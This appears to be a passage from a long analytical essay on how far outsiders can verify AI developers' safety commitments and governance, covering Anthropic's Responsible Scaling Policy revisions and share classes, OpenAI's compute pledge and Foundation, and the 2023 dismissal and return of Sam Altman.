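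But the demanding part of the RSP did not yet apply. Amodei said that Anthropic's models were still at the second safety level and approaching the third. The company had also already rewritten the policy once, in October 2024. The changes included extending the maximum interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six.

Soon afterwards, in May 2025, Anthropic passed a moderate test of its commitments by applying its third level of safeguards to the relevant models, at what it later called a reasonable cost. Nine months later, it withdrew the promise that could have required it to stop. Amodei's statement fairly summarised the past, but it would have misled anyone who used it to predict what Anthropic would do next.

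Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect 37 days after version 3.0, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed on 8 July. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) read the company's registration statement and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators but would not slow its development of frontier models unless the rest of the industry did too.

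### OpenAI's 20% of compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this problem over the next four years. The promise is harder to check than it looks, because the announcement did not say how much compute OpenAI had secured or give a schedule.

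Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute. If it promised 20 units in total over four years, it could have supplied 5 a year, or 1 in each of the first three years and 17 in the last. If it meant a fifth of an annual capacity of 100 units, it had to supply 20 a year. After the first year, OpenAI might therefore have delivered 20 units, 5 or only 1 and still have been keeping its promise. The promise also covered only compute secured by July 2023, so if OpenAI's capacity grew tenfold, a fifth of the original amount would be 2% of the new total.

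The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for chips and had never given it anything close to 20%. The sources also said OpenAI had not made clear how to calculate the figure.

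These accounts are consistent, and Leike was in a position to know. But Fortune's sources were anonymous, and none of the accounts includes a measured total. OpenAI could also dispute former staff's claim of a breach by arguing that it has until July 2027, or that safety research by other teams counts because it promised the compute for work on a problem, not to a particular team.

OpenAI could easily have made the promise measurable by stating the baseline in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), listing the projects that counted, and setting a minimum for each year. An auditor could then have compared the promise with records of which team used which chips, and outsiders could have learned that something was wrong without employees having to resign first.

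### Scoring many promises at once

A single dispute may not be representative, so some researchers have scored many companies against the same list. Wang, Huang and colleagues examined eight commitments that the US government obtained from fifteen companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights, and publishing safety reports.

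The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which gave 480 decisions across the 16 companies. They counted only documents the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole group settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%. OpenAI's high score does not show whether it kept its promise to the Superalignment team, because that promise was not one of the White House commitments. OpenAI missed the indicator for empowering trust and safety teams, which only Google and Inflection met.

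Companies scored worst on securing model weights. Eleven scored zero, and none scored above two thirds. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits the other results, because the average would be about 21% even if the remaining five companies had all scored two thirds. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34.4%.

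A zero meant that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which is different from finding a breach. A company might guard its weights well but score zero because it kept the details secret to avoid helping thieves. A point could be misleading too. The average score for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92.2%, partly because companies that made no such products passed automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned a point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

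The method therefore measures documentation more reliably than conduct. It also does not show whether a company acted because of its promise. For example, every company reported its models' capabilities, but they might have done so without a promise because it helps sell the models.

The Future of Life Institute's index is more recent, with evidence up to 3 June 2026, and covers more than formal promises. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, company documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. Anthropic scored 2.66 out of 4.3, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, so the scores are averages of their opinions, not counts of promises kept.

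The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn earlier pledges to pause on their own. If this is right, Anthropic's amendment was part of a wider retreat. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and that its panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates who share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that let anyone download and modify their models. These are good reasons to be cautious about the grades, but the claim about the pledges depends less on the panel's opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new policies.

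The institute says it cannot independently verify what companies tell it and has to assume official reports are truthful. Four of the nine companies did not complete its survey. A company that publishes a good policy and secretly ignores it could do well in either exercise.

Both studies also cover only one point in time. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, keeps a running record called Watchtower of changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations, which is better suited to catching amendments. The group argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that recent laws give voluntary frameworks legal weight but let companies decide what the frameworks contain and check their own compliance. A company that has to follow its own policy has a new reason to weaken it before it becomes inconvenient.

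### How to make revision checkable

There is a good case for letting companies revise their promises. When Anthropic wrote its first RSP, language models were little more than chat programs. By 2026 they could use computers and take long sequences of actions on their own. Tests left unchanged since 2023 would have missed many of the new risks. Anthropic also found that testing every three months led its staff to favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones.

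These arguments are strongest for methods, such as which tests to run and how often. They are weaker for the central promise, such as pausing when safeguards are inadequate, because a company will most want to escape that promise when keeping it becomes expensive. A policy could let staff update the methods freely but make the central promise harder to change.

Outsiders first need a dated archive of every version of a policy, with the exact differences marked. Anthropic's RSP requires the company to log changes, and the company described those from 2024 and 2025 in some detail. In the entry for version 3.0, the largest change, it called the new version a "comprehensive rewrite" and referred readers to a separate post. Copies held by someone outside the company would guard against unannounced edits and missing pages.

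The company should also publish its reasons, as Anthropic did at length. If it drops a promise because competitors are careless, outsiders can later ask whether it restored the promise when those competitors improved.

A notice period gives people time to object before a change takes effect. The RSP allows Anthropic to publish a new version on the day it takes effect, as it did with version 3.0. Ninety days' notice would have kept the old pledge in place until late May 2026. Changes that tighten a promise don't need a notice period. But many revisions tighten some parts and loosen others, so someone other than the company's management should decide whether a revision needs notice.

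A body whose consent the company needs could do that. Under version 3.0, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has a stronger role in one other decision. If Anthropic wants to proceed largely on the ground that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. But the board could remove this requirement by amending the policy, which only requires it to consult the trust.

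Finally, a change should not apply to a trigger that has already occurred. Anthropic's rules for amending the RSP contain no such limit, and an episode from 2025 shows why it matters. On 14 May, Anthropic narrowed its third-level security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. It first applied that level of safeguards the same month. Anthropic said that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past a model's restrictions, and that theft by a few employees would add little to it. That may be correct, but an outsider cannot tell from the dates alone whether the company was correcting a mistaken standard or lowering one it was about to miss.

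A company that sees a trigger coming could still amend its promise the day before. To prevent this, the notice period for amendments has to be longer than the warning the company is likely to get, and the old promise has to apply to any trigger that occurs before that period ends.

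## What the legal documents transfer

A board can rewrite a policy such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy on its own. Rights attached to shares are much harder to take away, because their owners usually have to agree. Some developers have therefore put some of their commitments about control into legal documents. These documents determine who has formal control, which is the legal right to decide. Real control is the ability to have one's decisions carried out, and someone can have either without the other.

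### Where to look for formal control

The easiest way to trace formal control is to start with one decision, such as dismissing the chief executive, and find out who is authorised to make it, who appoints and removes those people, and who can change the rules. The answers are often in different documents.

Delaware's corporation statute sets some limits that a company cannot remove, and default rules that apply where the company has not set its own. The certificate of incorporation ranks below the statute, and anyone can order a copy from the state. The bylaws rank below the certificate and cover matters such as how many directors must attend a meeting. Shareholders may also have contracts with one another about how to vote. If a trust owns some of the shares, its trust agreement (or trust deed) sets out what the trustees may do and who can replace them. A private company can generally keep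 the bylaws and these agreements secret.

A company that sells shares to the public has to reveal more. It attaches its certificate, bylaws and material contracts to its S-1 as exhibits, sometimes with passages blacked out. The exhibits matter more than the main text, which only summarises them. An S-1 is also a draft, which the company follows with amendments and, once it has set a price, a final prospectus. Anthropic warned on the cover of its S-1 that the information "is not complete and may be changed".

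### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's S-1 of 26 October 2026 divides votes and money among five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Full |
| F | Founder LLC, a company the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
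| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | Only where the law requires a vote | Full |

According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, the single Class F share's vote count adjusts so that it always has 50.1% of the general vote. If there were 1,000 Class A votes, the Class F share would have about 1,004. If Anthropic issued Class A shares carrying another 1,000 votes, the Class F share would have about 2,008. Selling new shares therefore cannot dilute the founders' majority.

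Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority decides most questions. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can therefore direct the Class F vote. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to the public shareholders.

The founders' financial stake is much smaller than their voting power. The holdings that Financial Express reproduced from the amended prospectus total about 1.7 billion Class A shares, roughly a tenth of the company. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that even a founder who gave away 98% would keep a say over the Class F vote.

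The new share classes depended on the offering, as Anthropic planned to issue the Class F share immediately before completing the sale and to authorise the Class E shares on completion. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company sold 956 million shares at $83 each, above its target range of $70 to $78, and that the founders sold more than 23 million. Of the $81.3 billion that buyers paid, about $79 billion therefore went to the company before fees and about $2 billion to the founders. The prospectus also set out plans to sell another $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

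### How the trust got its majority

The trust's power over the board grew in stages. Its outside counsel described the plan in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached certain milestones. Some of those milestones concerned fundraising, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical essay, quotes a timetable that put the second seat in July 2024 and the third in November 2024.

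The trustees did not fill the seats as soon as the timetable allowed. They chose Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025, by which time they should have been able to choose three directors. The board later grew to seven seats, and by May 2026 the trust had filled four of them by adding Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its appointees then made up a majority of the directors in office, but Kreps resigned the same month.

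His seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). One of the trust's own five seats was also empty when Anthropic filed its S-1. Anthropic had promised the trustees the power to elect a majority, and they were free to use it slowly, so none of this shows that Anthropic broke a promise. But someone who read only the share terms would have thought that the trust's directors outnumbered the others throughout the summer of 2026, when in fact the two groups were equal in number.

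### Who can dismiss the chief executive?

Anthropic's board selects and oversees the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trust has no direct power to dismiss him, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. It would have to work through the board, in three steps:

1. The trustees fill any empty Class T seat and replace any Class T director who they think is failing the company.
2. The four Class T directors vote to dismiss the chief executive. They win by four votes to three even if every other director objects.
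3. The board appoints a successor, for which the same four votes are enough.

The trustees cannot order their directors how to vote, because directors have a legal duty to use their own judgement. But the trustees can choose directors whose judgement they trust and remove them later.

If the four directors agree, the founders cannot use the Class F share to stop them, because it elects only the remaining directors. The founders could keep Amodei on the board after he lost his executive job, but they could not dismiss him alone, because they choose only a minority of the directors.

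With one Class T seat empty, the board that loops described had three trust-elected directors and three others: Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president; and Yasmin Razavi, elected by investors with preferred shares. A three-to-three vote would not dismiss anyone. By default, a Delaware board also needs a majority of all its seats, including empty ones, to hold a valid meeting, so three trust-elected directors could not hold one if the others stayed away, but four could.

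On most other questions, the certificate in force before the offering let the chief executive break a tie, provided he had no conflict of interest. If the board had split evenly over whether to delay a model, for example, Amodei could have decided. The trustees could have prevented this by electing a fourth director. To know who formally controls the company at a given moment, an outsider therefore has to count the directors in office as well as the board seats.

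The trust's power to choose most of the board also has a side effect that favours the founders. Because of this power, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules, including the requirement for an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. This position does not let her choose the directors the trust appoints, but she can influence who stands for the other seats.

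### Who can override the trust?

There is a reasonable case for letting someone overrule the trustees. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so they otherwise answer mainly to each other. Fortune (2026) gives the example of Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream company that Unilever bought but left with an independent board. After Ben & Jerry's announced in 2021 that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, several American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. Jesse Fried, a law professor, told Fortune that the board's members could do whatever they wanted, however much it hurt Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed".

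In 2023, Anthropic described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change its Long-Term Benefit Trust and the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required share of votes would rise as the trust gained power, but Anthropic did not publish the figures. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that, without those figures, Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked.

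The certificate in force just before the offering contained no such override. According to loops, converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required both the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes. Delaware law also gives a class of shareholders a separate vote on any amendment that would harm the special rights of its shares. loops inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an essay on an earlier version, also expected most of the stockholders' power over the trust to come from that agreement.

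An override in the trust agreement could work without changing the Class T share. If the agreement lets stockholders replace the trustees or tell them how to vote, the share keeps every right listed in the certificate, but stockholders can control how those rights are used. A certificate that appears to protect the trust completely is therefore weak evidence that the trust is safe.

Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The creation of the Class E shares would be consistent with his conclusion. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) earlier reported a plan to give employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues, and the S-1's cover limits Class E to "certain limited matters", which could include changing the trust.

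"Overrule" could mean reversing the trust's choice of a director, rewriting its powers or dissolving it, and Mowshowitz does not distinguish these in his summary. Each might need a different vote. To settle this, a reader needs the clause that specifies which classes vote on each change, what share of each class must agree, and whether the trustees must consent. Libnanews confirms only that the Class T arrangement has its own conditions for amendment.

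If Mowshowitz is right, the trust can act against outside investors or a chief executive who has lost his colleagues' support, but may not be able to act against the founders and staff together. That limit would help if the trustees became reckless, but it would also remove the trust's protection when a promise to hand over control matters most, which is when everyone inside the company wants to keep going. Employees who own shares may have strong reasons to support management, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave when its board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

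As of 7 October 2026, loops listed three agreements that Anthropic had not published:

- The trust agreement, which governs the trustees and probably contains the override.
- The Voting Agreement, to which the trust appears to be a party. It might bind the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.
- The Investors' Rights Agreement, which probably gives some powers to the director whom preferred shareholders elected.

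loops thought that Anthropic might publish the trust and voting agreements during the offering. The place to check is the list of exhibits to the S-1 and its amendments, and only the full agreements would answer the questions about the override. The trust itself has no duty to make public filings.

The certificate did require Anthropic to notify the trust before certain major actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. In the version that *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examined, the trust would have five calendar days to intervene before Anthropic sold or transferred shares with at least half the total votes. Five days is very little time for part-time trustees to understand a deal, elect new directors if necessary and get the board to meet.

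### When the founders leave

The founders lose their majority of the general vote if too few of them remain. According to Libnanews, a 450-day transition begins once Founder LLC has had fewer than three eligible founders as members for 90 consecutive days. Anthropic then takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The process takes at least 540 days in total. Lichtenberg's shorter description of the S-1 mentions only the 90 days, so a reader relying on it could expect the change about 15 months too early.

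Class A shareholders would then decide general matters and elect the directors whom the trust does not elect. The board's new three-year terms would limit how quickly these shareholders could change the board, because only about a third of the seats would normally come up for election each year.

The trust would keep its right to choose a majority of directors, because the Class T share has no expiry date. It would gain no extra seats and would still not manage the business, so Mowshowitz overstates the change in writing that the trust "will run Anthropic once enough founders leave". But no single group would hold a majority of the general vote any longer, which might make the trust harder to overrule.

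Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T share. KSL reports that even if someone not bound by Anthropic's mission obtained the share, directors would have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This is weak protection because the new holder could choose most of the directors who would interpret those provisions.

The end of the Class F share does transfer votes, with a numerical trigger and a deadline. But it depends on the founders leaving, not on any danger from AI or any finding by the trust. Incumbents can keep their majority by making sure that three of them stay.

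### OpenAI's Foundation

OpenAI's parent has broader rights over the board than Anthropic's trust does. In October 2025, OpenAI completed a recapitalisation, which changed the kinds of shares it has and who owns them. The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Its nonprofit parent, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, which OpenAI valued at roughly $130 billion. Microsoft had about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

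The Foundation has formal control of OpenAI Group because it has the right to appoint and remove all of the company's directors. This right is separate from its 26% stake, which would not normally be enough to control a company. On paper, the Foundation could replace the whole board, and the new board could replace the chief executive. Anthropic's trust has the right to appoint and remove directors for only a majority of seats.

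The Foundation also has a financial interest that Anthropic's trust lacks. If OpenAI doubled in value, the Foundation's original stake would gain another $130 billion. The Foundation must use its money for charitable purposes, so its directors would not profit personally, but they might still hesitate to stop a profitable product that funds the charity's work.

A parent can also have consent rights, which let it block particular decisions without running the company. If the Foundation holds a special class of shares, Delaware law gives it one such right, a separate vote on amendments that would harm that class's special rights. Its power to appoint the directors does not necessarily give it a veto over a merger, a large contract or the sale of a model. To confirm each veto, a reader would have to find it in OpenAI Group's certificate or in a contract. OpenAI is still private and does not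 plan to sell shares to the public until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. Filing an S-1 to go public would require it to publish far more of these terms.

The main weakness in the Foundation's formal control is the overlap between the two boards. After Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board. If the Foundation decides by simple majority, it needs six votes to remove a company director. The two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board would have to persuade at least four of the other nine to vote against a fellow company director or themselves.

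Shared directors know what the company is doing without having to rely on reports from its management, but they have also helped make the decisions they are supposed to review. The Foundation is therefore likely to act against the company only when much of the company's own board already agrees.

### Founders who control a company alone

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, has a majority of its votes because he owns most of its Class B shares, which have ten votes each. He can therefore decide who sits on the board, which chooses the chief executive. No trust or nonprofit parent elects any of Meta's directors. If Zuckerberg promised to hand over control in an emergency, Meta's ordinary share terms would let him decide whether to keep that promise.

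Elon Musk is in a similar position at SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company xAI in early 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* contrasts SpaceX's offering, which concentrated power in Musk, with Anthropic's plan to spread it among seven founders. Public shareholders cannot outvote the insiders at either company, but Anthropic's chief executive needs three other founders to agree before using the Class F share, and the trust chooses most of Anthropic's board.

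Founder control has become common in the United States. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures that Lichtenberg cites. Investors have often accepted founder control, but their acceptance is weak evidence that it protects the public. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who tried to raise the subject at its annual meetings.

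### What filings can and cannot verify

An outsider who follows a listed developer's filings over several years can establish:

- Which class of shares elects each group of directors, and who can remove them.
- Who is on the board, which seats are empty, and when a director or chief executive leaves. A listed company generally has four business days to report a departure.
- Whether the company has amended its certificate, with the old and new wording.
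- How many shares the founders and directors own, and whether a stated condition for ending their special votes is near.
- Which agreements the company has published in full and which it has only summarised.

The same filings usually cannot establish:

- What an unpublished trust or voting agreement allows, including who can dissolve the trust.
- How individual trustees or members of Founder LLC voted, or why they left a seat empty.
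- Whether trustees who own no shares are independent in other ways, such as friendships with the founders or hopes of a future job.
- Whether the people with the power to dismiss a chief executive would learn about a danger early enough to use it.
- Whether employees, investors and the suppliers of computing power would follow a new board's instructions.

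## Whether an overseer can use its powers

Filings may show that a board can replace the chief executive, but not that anyone would obey the replacement. OpenAI's directors used their formal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but they lacked real control and had to take him back five days later.

### Information and cooperation

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) uses a simple model to explain how one person can hold the right to decide while another makes the decisions. A principal (a board, say) and an agent (its chief executive) have to choose one of several projects, and neither knows at first which are good. The principal finds out with probability E and the agent with probability e. If the principal is informed, she picks the project she likes best. Otherwise she approves whatever an informed agent proposes, because a project she picked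 blindly could turn out far worse.

The agent's choice therefore prevails with probability

(1 − E) × e.

Suppose a part-time board has E = 0.1 and a full-time chief executive has e = 0.9. He makes the choice 81% of the time, although the board always has the right to overrule him. If the board studied the projects enough to raise E to 0.5, his share would fall to 45%.

The principal loses more real control when she has too much to supervise, when a decision is urgent, or when several superiors must agree before they can intervene. Anthropic's part-time trustees, who may get only five days' notice of a major deal, could face all these problems at once. Aghion and Tirole also show that an agent may share less information if the principal can overrule him and their goals are very different. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's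 directors learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards.

In the model, the agent carries out whatever the principal chooses, but real employees may refuse. Aghion and Tirole quote Herbert Simon's older definition, under which a boss has authority only if the worker lets her choose his actions, which he will generally do only within limits. Real control therefore requires cooperation as well as information. An overseer who wants to stop something needs less of both than one who wants to run the company, since she does not have to know which project is best. But she still has to learn of the danger in time, and someone has to carry out her order.

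### OpenAI, 17 to 22 November 2023

At the time, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent fully controlled its for-profit subsidiary and chose their own successors. Microsoft owned 49% of the subsidiary and had committed up to $13 billion, but had no vote in choosing the directors. The six directors were Altman; Greg Brockman, the chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three independent directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

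Sutskever described the preparations under oath in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of his testimony, he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but was waiting for a board whose majority was not "obviously friendly" with Altman. Several directors then left in quick succession. At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent the memo by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

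On Friday 17 November, the directors other than Brockman told Altman by video call that he was no longer chief executive or a director. Brockman also left the board and resigned from the company the same day. The board made Murati interim chief executive and announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Microsoft, which learned of the decision only moments beforehand, publicly promised to keep working with OpenAI.

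Fried and Reiter, relying mainly on press reports, describe how Microsoft, the investment firm Thrive Capital and OpenAI's senior managers then pressed for Altman's return. When executives warned that the company would not survive without him, a director replied that its destruction could be consistent with the board's mission. Sutskever testified that Toner said this and that he disagreed with her.

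He also testified that during the weekend the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic, a rival, would take over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know which side had proposed it. He opposed the idea, but the other directors were more open to it. The talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. This account is one participant's recollection.

On Sunday 19 November, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that it stood by its decision. In response, Microsoft announced that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would join it to lead a new AI research team.

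On Monday, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Investors were still trying to bring Altman back on Tuesday, and on Wednesday 22 November the board announced that he would be chief executive again. Every director except D'Angelo agreed to leave, and two new directors joined him. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

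### What the board lacked

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and appoint two successors within three days, but they lacked a workforce that would stay under someone else.

Poor preparation is the easiest problem to document. In the deposition transcript, Sutskever called the process "rushed" and the board "inexperienced". He had passed on second-hand claims, and it "didn't occur" to him to speak to the people involved. He had also not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. The board evidently had no firm promise of support from Murati. According to Fortune (2026), when Altman texted her for news during the crisis, she replied, "Sam this is very bad." But more preparation would have meant telling more people, and Sutskever believed that Altman would stop the plan if he heard about it.

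The board also gave weak public reasons for removing Altman, with no example of the lack of candour it alleged, so staff had little to weigh against the sudden loss of their leader. In court in 2026, the directors testified that they had removed him over his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports Murati's testimony that he would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite. Altman denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026, but his claims did not require it to decide whether the board had been right to remove Altman.

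Better reasons might have persuaded some of the 700. They could hardly have swayed Murati, who had supplied the evidence, or Sutskever, who had written the memo, yet both signed the letter. Sutskever's testimony suggests that he had wanted Altman gone but preferred to have him back once OpenAI seemed likely to collapse. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would serve its mission, but thought this was "definitely" not one of them.

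Employees who owned equity had a financial reason to prevent a collapse. Sutskever said that he was not worried about losing his own, though his lawyer stopped him from stating its value. ABC7 News reported in May 2026 that he later put his stake at about $7 billion. His denial is weak evidence about the motives of hundreds of other employees. Equity can explain why staff wanted the company to survive, but if they had resigned together without other jobs to go to, they would have lost their salaries and put their shares at risk.

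Microsoft offered the staff jobs the day before their letter, which named Microsoft as the destination. The offer made their threat to leave much more believable, because they could continue similar work under the same leaders at a rich employer. The order of events supports this explanation better than the others, although the pressure on the board had begun before the offer. Better preparation and fuller reasons might have kept more people on the board's side, but the staff would still have had another employer to go to.

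### Ben & Jerry's independent directors

Fried and Reiter compare OpenAI's crisis with the longer dispute between Unilever and the independent board of Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, they agreed on a board of eleven, nine of whom would choose their own successors. The board was responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and it could block some uses of the trademark. Unilever appointed the chief executive, who ran the business and directed the staff.

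The arrangement lasted two decades without open conflict. The board says its objection in 2008 stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont.

The dispute over sales in Israeli-occupied territory showed how little the directors could do without the chief executive. In July 2021 they decided to end the sales by not renewing the Israeli licensee's contract. The chief executive added a sentence to the announcement promising that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors objected, but the website's staff answered to him, so the directors had to give their own version to NBC News. In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit over the decision by permanently giving the licensee the rights needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories.

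The independent directors had some leverage through the courts. They sued Unilever in 2022, and it settled by agreeing to pay $5 million towards human rights and humanitarian groups and to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. A disagreement about how to carry out the settlement led to a second lawsuit in 2024. In late 2025 Unilever separated its ice cream business into a new company, Magnum, which limited the directors' terms to nine years. This removed the chair and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

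DeepMind's founders failed to secure a board with its own powers. Google bought the London AI laboratory in 2014, and for several years the laboratory's leaders tried to negotiate a more independent legal structure, partly because they did not want a single company to control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Google owned the company and funded its research, so the founders could not make it independent without Google's agreement.

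### Do guardians do too much or too little?

Fried and Reiter use the cases of Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI to criticise "self-appointed mission guardians", who can override investors in the name of a mission and answer only to themselves. They warn of "double trouble", where the guardians harm investors and also defeat their own mission. At OpenAI, the board endangered the whole company, most of its members lost their seats, and Altman stayed. Murati and Sutskever, whom Fried and Reiter count among the more safety-minded researchers, later left to found competing companies.

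The argument rests on limited evidence. Fried and Reiter know of only two firms with guardians that investors could not remove, and one of those arrangements worked tolerably for twenty years. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value soon after the 2021 announcement, but it also published disappointing results at about the same time. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

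It is also unclear whether the board's action made OpenAI less safe. Sutskever left months later and testified that he did so because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company. The former directors' testimony describes a dispute more about honesty and oversight than about a particular danger. Fried and Reiter accept that the directors may have had motives other than safety. Whatever their motives, the directors failed to establish that the board could remove its chief executive.

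The older and more common criticism is that guardians do too little. They need investors' money and the goodwill of large partners, and they fear losing founders and staff with equity, so they gradually accept whatever is profitable. Fried and Reiter expect something like this at OpenAI in the short run, because its new directors were presumably chosen to behave differently from the old ones, rivals have caught up, and engineers could continue an abandoned project elsewhere.

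One remedy for guardians who do too much is to let investors remove them. Fried and Reiter call Anthropic's override a "kill switch" for its trust, and think investors would be unlikely to use it if humanity were really in danger, partly because of how the public might react. But investors may not see the danger when the trustees do, and they have a financial reason not to. Fried and Reiter accept that the switch makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

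One remedy for guardians who do too little is to protect them and let the state hold them to their mission. In 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California required OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security. The attorneys general can also intervene if the Foundation neglects that mission, though Fried and Reiter doubt they would have the will or the means to do so.

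Each criticism describes part of what happened. Both boards had enough formal control to start a dispute but not enough real control to win it. Giving an overseer more resources would help it carry out bad decisions as well as justified ones, so it is worth checking how carefully an overseer investigates as well as how much it can do.

### Signs that an overseer can act

An overseer needs money and lawyers that management cannot withdraw. Ben & Jerry's directors were able to sue Unilever, but they alleged that it refused to pay them and threatened to limit their authority if they continued. Fried and Reiter understand that Anthropic's trust is entitled to a modest amount from the company for expenses. An outsider should ask whether a contract fixes the amount, whether it would cover a long dispute, and whether the trust's lawyers also work for the company.

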